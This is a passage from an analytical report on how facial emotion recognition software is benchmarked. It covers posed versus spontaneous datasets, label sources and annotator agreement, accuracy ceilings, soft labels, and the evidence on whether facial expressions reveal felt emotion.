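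BU-4DFE and UT-Dallas are well matched on head movement (4.5 against 5.7) and fairly close in clip length, which probably helps explain why Facet's scores on them are so close. The match also supports the claim by Dupré and colleagues that controlled conditions ruled out some obvious differences. Comparing these two datasets isolates the effect of posing better than comparing ADFES and DynEmo, where the 71-point gap also reflects very different head movement and clip length.

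The 14-database study can't cleanly separate how much of the gap comes from the faces and how much from the recordings. The researchers analysed prototypicality and the technical features separately, but the two overlap, since a tilted or moving head makes action units harder to detect and so lowers the measured prototypicality. Each database also contains almost entirely posed or almost entirely spontaneous expressions, so differences between the two kinds may also reflect differences in people, cameras and labelling methods.

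*Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) found that four datasets of spontaneous expressions did poorly on all three of its measures. It concluded that spontaneous expressions are harder to recognise and that these datasets don't suit recognition from still images. Still images don't show the timing of an expression, so the poor results could reflect the format as well as the expressions.

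### The same people recorded both ways

Researchers can address this by recording the same people, in the same room, making both posed and spontaneous expressions. A few earlier researchers did so on a small scale, including in a 1988 study where 20 people judged expressions from just four others. Cong and colleagues did it with 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese people and more than 1,200 clips.

The researchers began with the spontaneous expressions. Each person recalled events in which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, pride, compassion or love, and described each one in enough detail for someone else to understand how they had felt. For the posed expressions, the researchers then asked them to show, without speaking, how they would express each emotion to someone they knew. Afterwards, participants watched their own recordings and chose the stretch of up to five seconds that best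 represented each emotion. The clips averaged under three seconds, and the researchers removed the sound.

In the first study, 470 Dutch people judged the Dutch clips, and in the second, 438 Chinese people judged the Chinese ones. Each person saw either posed or spontaneous clips and picked one of the eight emotions, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

Dutch judges were right on 32.5% of the posed trials and 18.7% of the spontaneous ones, and Chinese judges on 40.2% and 18.7%. The judges' margin above chance was more than three times as large for posed expressions as for spontaneous ones in the Netherlands, and more than four times as large in China.

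| Emotion | Dutch, posed | Dutch, spontaneous | Chinese, posed | Chinese, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.6% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 8.1% |
| Disgust | 40.8% | 16.7% | 44.2% | 5.9% |
| Fear | 28.2% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| Sadness | 33.6% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 20.2% |
| Joy | 57.4% | 32.3% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| Pride | 26.1% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 14.7% |
| Compassion | 21.5% | 19.5% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
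| Love | 17.2% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 11.1% |

The gap between posed and spontaneous expressions is widest for anger, disgust, fear, sadness and joy, the emotions that commercial classifiers also cover. Their average recognition rate falls from 39% for posed expressions to 19% for spontaneous ones in the Netherlands, and from 47% to 20% in China. Love and compassion were hard to recognise even when posed, so their recognition rates had less room to fall. Chinese judges labelled spontaneous disgust correctly only 5.9% of the time, less than half the rate expected from guessing.

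Judges recognised negative emotions better than positive ones in the posed clips, but the reverse was true in the spontaneous clips. The people in the clips had reported feeling the positive emotions more strongly while remembering them. Cong and colleagues suggest that people may also hold back negative expressions when they talk to others. If so, a benchmark with mostly posed anger and disgust would make a classifier look strong on the emotions that people show least clearly in conversation.

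In the third study, which combined the two sets, 1,500 Dutch and Chinese people each judged 64 clips, posed and spontaneous, from both countries. For clips from their own country, they were right on 33.6% of posed trials and 24.3% of spontaneous ones. For clips from the other country, they were right on 32.0% and 23.7%. Judging the other culture's expressions lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while judging spontaneous rather than posed expressions lowered it by eight or nine.

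This gap is smaller at least partly because the researchers kept only clips that judges from the same country had recognised above chance in the first two studies. About 84% of the posed clips passed this filter, but only 56% of the spontaneous ones. This removed many of the least recognisable spontaneous clips, so the first two studies give a better idea of the full difference.

### How far the same-person comparison reaches

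Cong and colleagues removed the differences in people and cameras, but a few other differences remained. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same clips, adds that people could repeat a pose until they were satisfied with it. People normally tell a memory to a camera only once. They chose their own best moments in both cases, but had better material to choose from when they had posed.

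Some of the spontaneous clips show people talking. Speech moves the lips and jaw, which can hide an action unit or look like one, and with the sound removed judges couldn't tell which movements came from speech. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that people often show emotion while speaking in daily life, so the clips are realistic in that respect. That argument is reasonable for a classifier used on interviews or video calls, but the clips are a poor match for one used on silent viewers of an advertisement.

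The "spontaneous" expressions were social, because people were trying to make a listener understand how they had felt, unlike a student reacting to a film alone. The posing instruction was even more social, because it asked them to express the emotion to someone they knew. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* reports that communicating an emotion to others increases movements of the mouth, cheeks and jaw more than those of the eyes and brows. The posers also had to convey the emotion with their faces alone, without words. People posing for a laboratory camera with no audience in mind might be less expressive, which would make the gap smaller.

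Participants probably felt less emotion while retelling the events than during them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Dutch participants rated their emotion at 8.0 for the event and 5.6 for the retelling, and Chinese participants rated theirs at 8.4 and 6.7. Stronger feelings might have produced clearer expressions. Cong and colleagues also didn't control the strength of the muscle movements, so they can't say whether judges did better on posed clips because the expressions were bigger or because they were less ambiguous. They offer both explanations and a third, that spontaneous expressions depend more on the situation and the voice, which the clips left out.

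The judges were people, and a classifier's accuracy might fall more or less than theirs did when the same person stops posing. A classifier would not get bored or inattentive, but it would lack the judges' experience of how people look when they talk. Running commercial products on these clips would give a far better estimate of how much posing raises a classifier's score than comparing separate databases can.

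## Where emotion labels come from and which emotions they allow

When Facet classified smiling people in surprise and fear clips as happy, these counted as errors because the labels came from the film or task. If a panel of viewers had labelled the same clips, they might have chosen happiness for many of them, which would have raised Facet's score without any change to the software. A true positive rate therefore depends on who chose the labels, what they based them on, and which words they could choose from.

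### Sources of a label

The label on a posed clip is usually the emotion the person was asked to show. A BU-4DFE clip is labeled anger because a psychologist asked for anger, so a classifier is correct when it names the emotion the person was trying to show. The label matches the request even if the acting is poor. In a small test described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013), Goodfellow collected 1,500 pictures of members of his laboratory acting out the six basic emotions and a neutral face. Human judges named the intended expression about 68% of the time, give or take five points. The labels contained no mistakes, so the judges' errors came from unconvincing acting or from misreading the faces.

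Researchers label most spontaneous clips with the emotion that the film, picture or task was meant to provoke. A correct answer therefore means that the software named the intended emotion. Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025), in *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, warn that this label is wrong when a viewer reacts differently than planned, for instance with surprise or disgust at a scene chosen as amusing. The viewer may also feel two emotions at once. Anger is especially hard to provoke in a laboratory when people know they are being filmed.

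The makers of UT-Dallas labelled its clips by their own judgement instead of by the film shown, so a student who laughs at a frightening scene needn't be labelled as afraid. But nothing else supports the labels. In the table that Kim and colleagues compiled, UT-Dallas has no self-reports, observer ratings, action-unit codes or software check. For half of their clips, Dupré and colleagues were therefore measuring how well eight products agreed with the people who built the database.

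Researchers can also ask the person in the clip what they felt. The software is then correct when it names the feeling the person reported, which is closer to what most buyers want to know. But people may misremember a feeling or give the answer that makes them look better. If a questionnaire offers only a few words, someone with mixed feelings has to pick one. And if someone felt sad without showing it, the software is marked wrong for describing the face accurately.

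When observers label a clip by vote, a correct answer means that the software's answer matched the emotion most of them thought they saw. Kim and colleagues write that researchers typically consider such votes more objective than self-reports, because observers are less prone to memory errors and to giving socially desirable answers. But observers can all be wrong about what the person felt, and recruiting them takes money and effort.

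Kim and colleagues' review narrowed 1,081 search results down to 25 public databases of spontaneous, moving expressions. At least 17 include self-reports, but only six include human observers' judgments of the clips, and only three include both (BP4D-Spontaneous, DynEmo and PEDFE). A database with self-reports doesn't necessarily use them as its labels, so to interpret a score, a buyer has to check which kind of label the testers used.

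Researchers also used facial analysis software to check the clips in seventeen databases. This takes little effort and is consistent, but it risks circularity. If researchers keep or relabel clips based on one program's output, the clips become an easy test for similar programs.

Eight of the 25 databases include action-unit coding, which describes facial movements rather than emotions. To score an emotion classifier against these codes, someone has to translate them into emotions, so a correct answer means that the face matched the chosen pattern. The emotion labels in EmotioNet, a collection of a million web images, come from such a translation. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) reports that an EmotioNet image with AU1, AU2, AU12 and AU25 counts as "happily surprised". Software detected the units in 900,000 of the images with an accuracy of about 80%, so some of the labels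 are based on movements that weren't there. Accurate codes can be ambiguous too. In the translation guide used in *AffectNet+* (Fard, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), all five units listed for surprise are also listed for fear.

Web-collected sets often start from a search word. For FER2013, a set of 35,887 small greyscale pictures, researchers searched Google Images for nearly 600 phrases built on 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged". People removed pictures that looked wrongly labelled, and two of the researchers then mapped the emotion words to seven labels.

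The filtering by people matters a great deal. The faces in AffectNet, for example, also came from emotion-related searches, but 12 hired annotators labelled them afresh. They labelled 4% of the images from searches for fear as fear and 29% as happiness. Of the images from searches for anger, they labelled 12% as anger and 30% as happiness.

### Emotions that aren't on the list

Labelling emotions requires a list of words, and tests of commercial software usually keep only six of them. The UT-Dallas database also has clips of boredom, disbelief, laughter, puzzlement and neutral faces. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* started with 5,591 clips and excluded 1,179 with labels outside the six, such as pride. That would leave 4,412, but the paper analysed 3,812, so either it also excluded other clips or one of the figures is a misprint.

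Leaving out clips of emotions the software has no label for, such as pride, is fair because the software would get every one of them wrong. In a shop or a classroom, though, the software also has to process faces showing such emotions, including boredom and confusion.

AffectNet gives an idea of how often faces fit none of the six basic emotions. Published counts of its hand-labelled images vary, but the original paper lists about 367,000 with a usable face. Annotators marked 13% of these as uncertain or as none of the eight available labels, which were the six basic emotions, contempt and neutral. The "none" group included sleepy, bored, confused, ashamed and focused faces. Another 22% were neutral. The images came from searches for emotional faces, so ordinary footage probably contains a larger share of faces that fit none of the six.

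The benchmark versions of AffectNet drop images labeled "none" or "uncertain". According to *Bridging the Gaps* (2024), researchers use either a seven-label version or an eight-label one that adds contempt.

### Why happiness is the easiest label

Happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion on the list. Four of the others are unpleasant, and surprise can be either. Someone who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones will get happiness right but have to guess between anger, disgust, fear and sadness. In the 14-database study, Facet recognised happiness better than any other emotion and scored above 50% on it across the databases.

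This advantage can account for much of a benchmark score. A program that only detects smiles could label clips with a smile "happiness" and pick one of the other five emotions at random for the rest. If every happy clip in the UT-Dallas set that Dupré and colleagues used contained a smile and no other clip did, the program would get all 196 happy clips right and about a fifth of the other 274, for a score of 53%. Facet probably scored about 56% on the same clips.

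Happiness is easy to recognise partly because the list of emotions is short, and partly because a smile is easy to see. When Cong and colleagues offered their judges joy, pride, compassion and love, the judges recognised joy most easily and did much worse on the other three. A six-emotion benchmark doesn't test whether software can tell these four apart. Kim and colleagues add that the single label "happiness" hides differences between states such as amusement, enthusiasm and liking.

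### How the list changes the score

Researchers who combine databases have to merge their labels. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* counts "annoyed" and "grumpy" as anger, "amusement" as happiness, and "profile" as neutral, although "profile" seems to describe a camera angle more than an expression.

Merging or dropping a label can change a score a lot. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues had ten people relabel each FER2013 picture, with contempt added to the list of emotions. They trained a network on the relabeled set, FER+, and published how often the network gave each answer for each emotion. From those figures, we can calculate how the same answers would have scored with shorter lists.

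| Label list | Labels | Random guessing | Average of the per-emotion rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FER+ list | 8 | 12.5% | 63% |
| Contempt dropped | 7 | 14.3% | 71% |
| Contempt dropped, disgust merged with anger | 6 | 16.7% | 79% |

The score rises by 16 points, while the score for random guessing rises by only four. With the original labels, the network recognised 4% of the contempt pictures and called most of them neutral. It recognised 26% of the disgust pictures and called 58% of them anger, which counts as correct once anger and disgust share a label. Both emotions are rare in the test set. The published percentages are consistent with about 24 contempt pictures and 19 disgust pictures, so the share of all pictures that the network got right would rise by only about one point.

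Adding "neutral" to a list of six emotions usually lowers the true positive rates for those emotions. The chance of guessing correctly falls from one in six to one in seven, and weak expressions can be mislabelled as neutral. The FER+ network labelled 68% of the sad faces correctly and called 23% of them neutral. Without the neutral option, it would have labelled about 88% correctly if it had split those 23% among the remaining labels in the same proportions as the other sad faces.

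An "other" option also lowers the chance level, though it doesn't necessarily lower people's scores.

Some databases have fewer than six emotions. ISED, recorded in India, contains only happiness, surprise, sadness and disgust. People who guess among those four will be right 25% of the time, while software that guesses among six will be right only 17% of the time, because two of its possible answers are always wrong. Comparing people with software on such a database is fair only if both choose from the same list.

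### How often annotators agree

Annotators often disagree even when they use the same list of emotions. Goodfellow estimated human accuracy on FER2013 at 65% (±5 points), close to the 68% for his laboratory's posed pictures. He and his co-authors concluded that label errors don't make the task much harder for people.

Other annotators did worse, matching the FER2013 label only 58.2% of the time in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016), even though they could see a running score. Their results varied by ±8.0 points, which may be a standard deviation. Fleiss' kappa was 0.574, almost the same as the 0.58 among the observers in the eight-product test.

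The FER+ team tested how many votes a stable label needs. They first stopped collecting votes once two people agreed, but they weren't satisfied with the quality and moved to ten votes per picture. For 10,000 pictures, they then treated the majority of the ten votes as the right answer and checked how often a smaller panel would have reached it. Three people matched it 46% of the time, five people 67% and seven people more than 80%. If the smaller panels came from the same ten voters, as seems likely, these figures are too high, because each panel helped decide the answer it was checked against.

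AffectNet has one annotator per image because its makers lacked the time and money for more. To measure agreement, they had two annotators independently label 36,000 images, and the two agreed on 60.7%. Agreement was highest for happiness, at 79.6%, and was 50.8% for neutral. It was 9.6% for images that one annotator had marked as none of the eight labels. The annotators often confused fear with surprise. When one chose fear, the other chose surprise about 15% of the time.

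The makers reserved these 36,000 images as a test set, so they had to settle the disagreements between annotators. If one annotator had chosen the emotion in the search phrase, they used that label, which resolved 29.5% of the disagreements. For the rest, about 28% of the test set, they picked one of the two labels at random. Published scores usually come from a separate validation set of 500 pictures per label, where only one annotator labeled each picture.

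Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, asked 13 people to relabel 800 AffectNet images. Only 17% of the 10,400 votes matched the original label, barely better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. (Their discussion section gives the match rate as 13%, which doesn't fit the vote count.) Many votes went to neutral or happy, which people often chose for images originally labeled contempt.

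A trained annotator had picked the 800 images for being confusing, so the result doesn't mean that 83% of AffectNet's labels are wrong. It does show that the original labels carry little information about such images. The 13 people agreed much more on how pleasant each expression looked (an average correlation between two people of 0.87) than on the pattern of emotion labels (0.55).

RAF-DB, a set of about 30,000 web images, has the most annotators per image, around 40. *Bridging the Gaps* and *Navigating Label Ambiguity for Facial Expression Recognition in the Wild* (2025) both report the number of annotators, but neither gives an agreement rate. Labels chosen by 40 votes should be much more stable than AffectNet's, which come from one annotator each. The usual benchmark includes only the 15,339 images with a single basic label and leaves out those with compound labels such as "happily surprised".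 That probably makes RAF-DB scores higher than they would be on a random selection of web faces.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Software can score above human agreement on FER2013. The winner of the original contest reached 71.2%, and *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports 73.28%, compared with Goodfellow's 65% for people. A network trained on thousands of FER2013 pictures can learn the habits of the people who sorted them, which a new annotator can't know.

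Agreement between two people also underestimates the ceiling, because both make mistakes. Suppose every face has one right answer and each annotator gives it with probability *a*. If they make mistakes independently and rarely choose the same wrong label, they agree with a probability of about *a*². Averaged over AffectNet's eight labels, the two annotators agreed 66% of the time, which makes *a* about 81%. A program that was always right would therefore score about 81% against one annotator's labels.

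The annotators could also answer "none", "uncertain" or "no face", but the software can't. If we leave out the cases where an annotator gave one of these answers, agreement rises to about 72% and the ceiling to about 85%.

*Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026) lists earlier systems, the best of which scored 63.8% on AffectNet's eight labels. A second annotator chose the same label as the first about as often. By this estimate, systems could still improve, but a score of 95% would be suspicious.

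The calculation assumes that each face has one right answer. If 60% of people see surprise in a face and 40% see fear, even the best program will match a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time. Collecting more votes helps because the majority label of a large panel is more predictable than one person's choice. Kim and Wallraven report a best score of 89.75% on FER+, compared with 70.22% on FER2013, which has the same pictures with the old labels. The two scores come from different studies, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

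Fard and colleagues tried to separate clear images from ambiguous ones. They trained models on the AffectNet images that had at least two annotators, then compared the models' top answer with the human label for every image in the training set. They called an image easy if the two matched, which happened for 67.5% of images, and difficult if the human label wasn't in the models' top three answers. A standard network scored 85.9% when trained and tested on easy images and 34.3% when trained and tested on difficult ones.

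The method puts both ambiguous faces and wrongly labelled ones in the difficult group, so it can't separate the two. The easy images are by definition those that a neural network had already labelled the same way as the annotator, so another network was likely to do well on them.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of votes each emotion received, instead of only the emotion with the most votes. If six of ten people see surprise in a picture and four see fear, the ordinary (hard) label is surprise and the soft label is 0.6 surprise and 0.4 fear.

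Developers can train a network on soft labels by penalising it according to how far its output is from the votes. A common penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is an emotion's share of the votes and *q* is the probability the network gives that emotion. The table shows the penalty, calculated with natural logarithms, for three possible outputs for this picture.

| Network output | Answer under the hard label | Penalty under the soft label |
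|---|---|---|
| Surprise 0.60, fear 0.40 | Correct | 0.67 |
| Surprise 0.98, fear 0.02 | Correct | 1.58 |
| Surprise 0.45, fear 0.55 | Wrong | 0.72 |

With the hard label, the first two outputs are equally correct and the third is wrong. With the soft label, the third is almost as good as the first, and the second is by far the worst because it is overconfident.

Barsoum and colleagues compared four ways of using the ten votes and trained the network five times with each. Training on the full spread of votes gave an accuracy more than one point higher than training on the majority label. The gain is small, but they measured accuracy against the majority label, which does not reflect whether a network can identify ambiguous faces.

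When people's votes on a face are split, the face may show a mixture of emotions, or people may disagree about a face that shows only one. Barsoum and colleagues asked each person for the single dominant emotion, so the votes can't distinguish these cases. Cardia Neto and colleagues gave people a slider for each emotion, so one person could report a mixture.

Soft labels need more annotators. Barsoum and colleagues put the price of one vote at one or two US cents. At that price, ten votes per image come to about $3,600 to $7,200 for FER2013 and $45,000 to $90,000 for 450,000 AffectNet images. Fard and colleagues considered it too expensive to train people to assign soft labels, so they used their models' confidence scores. Those scores reflect the models' uncertainty, which doesn't necessarily match how much people would disagree.

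Cardia Neto and colleagues used a different method to estimate the probability of each emotion in each image without collecting new votes. AffectNet's annotators had also rated how pleasant and how excited each face looked. The researchers estimated a third value, how much in control the person seemed, and compared all three with the values that a 1977 study had linked to emotion words.

To check the automatic labels, the researchers had 22 people rate 126 images with the sliders. The average probability of each emotion was similar in the labels and the ratings, but the two could still differ on individual images. The largest gaps were for contempt, fear and neutral. Neutral was higher in the automatic labels, perhaps because the slider task had no neutral option and the researchers calculated it as the remainder after the other sliders.

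The top emotion predicted by a network trained on the new labels matched AffectNet's original label about 42% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the best ordinary system. The network had learned to match a different set of labels, so the lower score doesn't show that it recognizes expressions less well. But a developer who switches to soft labels may score lower on the benchmarks that buyers already know.

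## Whether an expression shows what a person feels

Even a perfect score on the eight-product test would not show whether the people in the clips felt angry or happy, because the labels don't depend on what they felt. The labels for the posed clips are the emotions a psychologist asked for, and the labels for the spontaneous clips are what each face seemed to show to the people who made the UT-Dallas database. Inferring feelings from a perfect score requires assuming that emotions show on the face in a regular way, and psychologists still disagree about how far that is true.

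### Three questions about a face

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three questions that researchers often treat as one. The first is how regularly a felt emotion leads to a particular expression (production). The second is how well other people can tell from the face what the person feels (perceptual accuracy). The third is how people interpret and respond to a face, whatever the person feels (perception alone).

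Suppose an irritated waiter smiles at a rude customer. A researcher studying production would ask why the waiter smiled, and one studying accuracy would ask whether the customer noticed the irritation. A researcher studying perception would only need to know that the customer saw a friendly face.

Testing accuracy requires knowing what the person felt. A posed clip offers no felt emotion to compare with the answer, so it can only test perception. Facet's 97% score on the posed clips of ADFES and CK shows that it could identify the emotion a face was meant to show. Dawel and colleagues suggest treating such results as measures of consensus. They add that high consensus is a weak standard, since people also agree about the emotions of emoticons.

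Consensus about which emotion a face shows can still matter a great deal. Dawel and colleagues compare it with research on trustworthy-looking faces, where people's impressions are poor guides to who is trustworthy but influence votes and criminal sentences.

A spontaneous clip can test whether a product detects what a person felt only if the clip's label comes from evidence of that feeling, such as a self-report. The UT-Dallas labels don't come from such evidence, so the spontaneous half of the eight-product test also measured how well the products matched perceived emotion.

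Posed faces may not even be a good test of perception, because many of them don't look real. Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate each face in samples from four collections. These collections had supplied the faces for two-thirds of the face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience from 2000 to 2020. Raters scored each expression from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine), and used a second scale to rate how natural it looked. The table shows the share of faces with an average rating below zero, averaged over the four collections.

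| Emotion | Rated fake | Rated unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Sadness | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| Surprise | 44.5% | 14.4% |
| Fear | 59.8% | 35.4% |
| Anger | 67.7% | 41.5% |
| Disgust | 72.1% | 46.7% |

The raters accepted most of the smiles and rejected most of the angry and disgusted faces. People often smile on purpose, so a posed smile may be close to the smiles people make in everyday life. A posed disgusted face probably isn't close to everyday expressions of disgust, which could be another reason classifiers do better on happiness than on other emotions.

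Findings can reverse when researchers switch from posed to spontaneous faces. In a 1978 experiment that Dawel and colleagues describe, people judged whether someone on film was expecting an electric shock. Patients with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than healthy people when the expressions were posed, but better when they were spontaneous.

### How often an emotion produces the expected face

Some of the clearest evidence on whether people show what they feel comes from experiments on surprise, which is easy to cause in a laboratory. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, describe one by Schützwohl and Reisenzein. Participants left the laboratory expecting to step into the corridor, but found a new room with green walls and a red office chair. Only 5% widened their eyes, raised their eyebrows and opened their mouths, which is the complete pattern for surprise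 in Basic Emotion Theory. Another 17% only widened their eyes and raised their eyebrows. Participants believed they had been more expressive than they were, which may help explain why the link between feeling and face seems so obvious.

Results for other emotions were similar. About a third of people with a spider phobia showed some part of the fear expression when they faced a live tarantula. In studies of anger, at most 35% of those who reported it frowned or tightened their eyelids or lips. Amusement was the exception, since many people smiled or laughed at jokes and tickling.

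People also make the expressions without feeling the emotion. Researchers found that bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins, even after knocking them all down, but often smiled when they turned to their friends. A camera above the pins would have given a classifier very different evidence about the same happy people than one behind the players.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pools the results of separate studies in three meta-analyses to measure the link between the six basic emotions and their predicted facial expressions.

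| What counted as a match | Average result |
|---|---|
| The full predicted expression, coded with the Facial Action Coding System | 0.13 |
| A full or partial expression, coded with that system or another | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression | 0.30 |

The first two figures measure co-occurrence, where 1 would mean that an emotion and its expression always occurred together. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and it varied from sample to sample. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted expressions.

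### Two meanings of "reliably"

In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported in that field and in personality research. They seem to be referring to the correlation of 0.30, which would put the typical finding at about 0.2.

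They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out studies that would have raised the figures. The main analyses of happiness excluded studies of amusement, the emotion most strongly linked with smiling, and studies that follow the same person through changing levels of emotion. Tcherkassof and Dupré describe one study that seems to be of this second kind, in which Rosenberg and Ekman showed people emotional films and had them report their feelings moment by moment. The reports and the facial expressions agreed closely, both in timing and in the emotion.

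Excluding amusement is hard to defend if the question is about software, because most classifiers would label an amused face as happy and most buyers would accept that label. The studies that follow one person over time apply to fewer uses. They suggest that software could detect when a particular viewer becomes more amused, even if it couldn't tell from a single clip how amused a stranger is.

Durán and Fernández-Dols replied in the same issue of *Emotion* and kept to their conclusion. The two sides judge the same figures by different standards. Witkower and colleagues compare the link between emotion and expression with other links in psychology, most of which are weaker. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether an emotion produces its expression regularly enough for the expression to signal it.

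Someone buying a classifier to judge individuals needs the stricter standard. A correlation of 0.30 means the strength of the expression accounts for 9% of the variation in the strength of the feeling. If we pick two people at random and guess that the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling, we'll be right about 60% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

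A full expression can be much more common among people who feel an emotion and still be a poor guide to who feels it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 viewers are angry, and that 13% of the angry viewers and 3% of the others show the full expression of anger. Angry viewers are then more than four times as likely to show it, a difference too large to be chance in a group this size. But the expression appears on only 13 angry viewers and on 27 who aren't angry. A detector that recognized the expression perfectly would miss 87 of the 100 angry viewers, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would not be angry.

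Facial expressions can be more informative about a group's average feelings than about one person's. If a company shows each of two advertisements to several hundred people, a weak link between amusement and smiling may be enough to tell which one was funnier. The comparison only works if other causes of smiling, such as having friends in the room, are the same for both audiences.

### Self-reports, observers and a classifier on the same clips

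Few researchers have compared what people felt with how observers and a commercial classifier labeled their facial expressions. Tcherkassof and Dupré did so with DynEmo, one of the databases of spontaneous expressions on which Facet had scored badly.

For DynEmo, a private company recruited 358 people with an average age of 48 for what they believed was a study of an "ergonomic visual task". Each person did one of 11 tasks designed to cause a positive, negative or neutral state, such as watching television commercials or testing faulty software. Hidden cameras filmed them while they sat alone, so they had little reason to control their faces. Afterwards, they rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they had felt each of the six basic emotions, as well as pride, curiosity, boredom, shame, humiliation and disappointment. The participants learned about the filming and could refuse the use of their recordings.

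Next, 1,383 students watched the recordings. They pressed the space bar to mark where an emotional moment began and ended, then watched each moment again and chose one of the 12 emotions or none of them. This is a looser task than the usual forced choice. Each student had at most 30 minutes. Of the 358 recordings, 232 got enough annotations, with an average of 29 each.

Tcherkassof and Dupré then ran the version of Affdex from the eight-product test on the 232 recordings. They used the odds rule from that test to reduce the students' annotations and the software's scores to one answer each per recording. The right answer was the basic emotion that the person in the recording had rated highest. They excluded recordings in which two emotions tied for highest, which left about 145.

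| Emotion the person reported | Recordings | Observers correct | Affdex correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Disgust | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fear | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Happiness | 72 | 35 | 32 |
| Sadness | 12 (13 for Affdex) | 1 | 2 |
| Surprise | 43 | 19 | 8 |
| Total | 144 (145 for Affdex) | 62 (43%) | 43 (30%) |

In half of the recordings, happiness was the emotion people reported most strongly. Always answering "happiness" would have scored 50%, more than either the observers or Affdex. Cohen's kappa, which like Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 for the observers and 0.07 for Affdex. With each emotion weighted equally, Affdex averaged 17%, the same as random guessing among six labels.

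Affdex labelled 41 recordings as disgust, but only one showed a person who had mainly felt disgust. Eighteen showed people who had mainly felt happy.

Affdex also matched the observers poorly, agreeing with them on 80 of 229 recordings (35%) by the published counts. It matched the self-reports on 30%, so scoring it against the observers' judgments instead would have raised its score only slightly on these recordings.

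The design probably makes the link between feeling and face look weaker than it is. The researchers ignored the six other emotions when they chose the correct label, so a person who mostly felt bored could count as surprised. One rating had to cover a whole recording, the longest of which ran for almost 25 minutes, and observers and software also had to give each recording a single label. The tasks may also have been too mild to cause visible expressions. Tcherkassof and Dupré reply that studies with stronger triggers have also failed to produce the expected faces, and that happiness did show in their own recordings.

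The paper also uses the results to compare two theories. Under Basic Emotion Theory, the face shows the emotion, and any person or machine that knows the pattern can read it. Under the constructivist approach, the observer works out an emotional meaning from the face, the situation and past experience, so people should do better than software, as they did here. But the software tested, Affdex, had come sixth of eight in the earlier test, and a better product might have closed the gap. Both people and software scored low, which is stronger evidence against reading feelings from faces than the gap between them is for either theory.

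### Four tests for a link between face and feeling

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on inferring emotion from facial movements, sets out four criteria that such an inference has to meet: reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity.

Reliability means that people who feel an emotion usually make the expression associated with it. If angry people usually scowl, a scowl detector will find most of them. Barrett writes in the Scientific American article *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* that people in urban cultures scowl in anger, or make some of the movements of a scowl, only about 35% of the time. The detector would therefore miss about 65% of cases of anger.

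Specificity means that people make the expression only, or nearly only, when they feel that emotion. Without it, the detector would also pick out people who scowl for other reasons. The smiling bowlers are a problem for specificity, as are the 27 imaginary viewers who looked angry but weren't. Tcherkassof and Dupré cite another example, observations of infants who made "fear" faces in situations that had nothing to do with fear.

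For some posed databases, researchers told people which muscles to move for each emotion, for example to wrinkle the nose and part the lips for disgust. Everyone asked for disgust therefore made roughly the same face, and nobody made it for another emotion. Software trained on these clips learns a link between face and emotion that the instructions created.

Generalizability means that the link holds across situations and groups of people. The best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that Americans identified the intended emotions with high accuracy, and that the Papua New Guineans recognised Americans' posed expressions. Because the faces were posed, the result is about perception and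 doesn't establish how often grieving people in either place make that face.

Later researchers questioned even the agreement about posed faces. Gendron and colleagues, whose work Tcherkassof and Dupré summarise, asked Himba people in Namibia and Hadza people in Tanzania to sort photographs of faces. When the researchers didn't supply emotion words, participants tended to describe actions, such as looking or smelling, instead of feelings.

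Validity requires that the person making an expression is in the emotional state in question. Even if an expression appeared regularly, in only one kind of situation and all over the world, researchers would still need independent evidence of the feeling. That evidence is hard to get because self-reports are fallible and, as Tcherkassof and Dupré note, there is no objective way to measure a feeling without asking. A weak match between self-reports and faces may therefore partly reflect errors in the self-reports.

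### Evidence for a closer link

Defenders of Basic Emotion Theory have long used display rules to explain why people don't always show what they feel. These rules, which Ekman and his colleagues proposed, are social norms about which emotions to show and when. A passenger whose luggage is lost, for example, may feel furious but look polite. Dawel and colleagues accept that people regulate their faces this way much of the time, and conclude that unfiltered expressions of emotion are rare.

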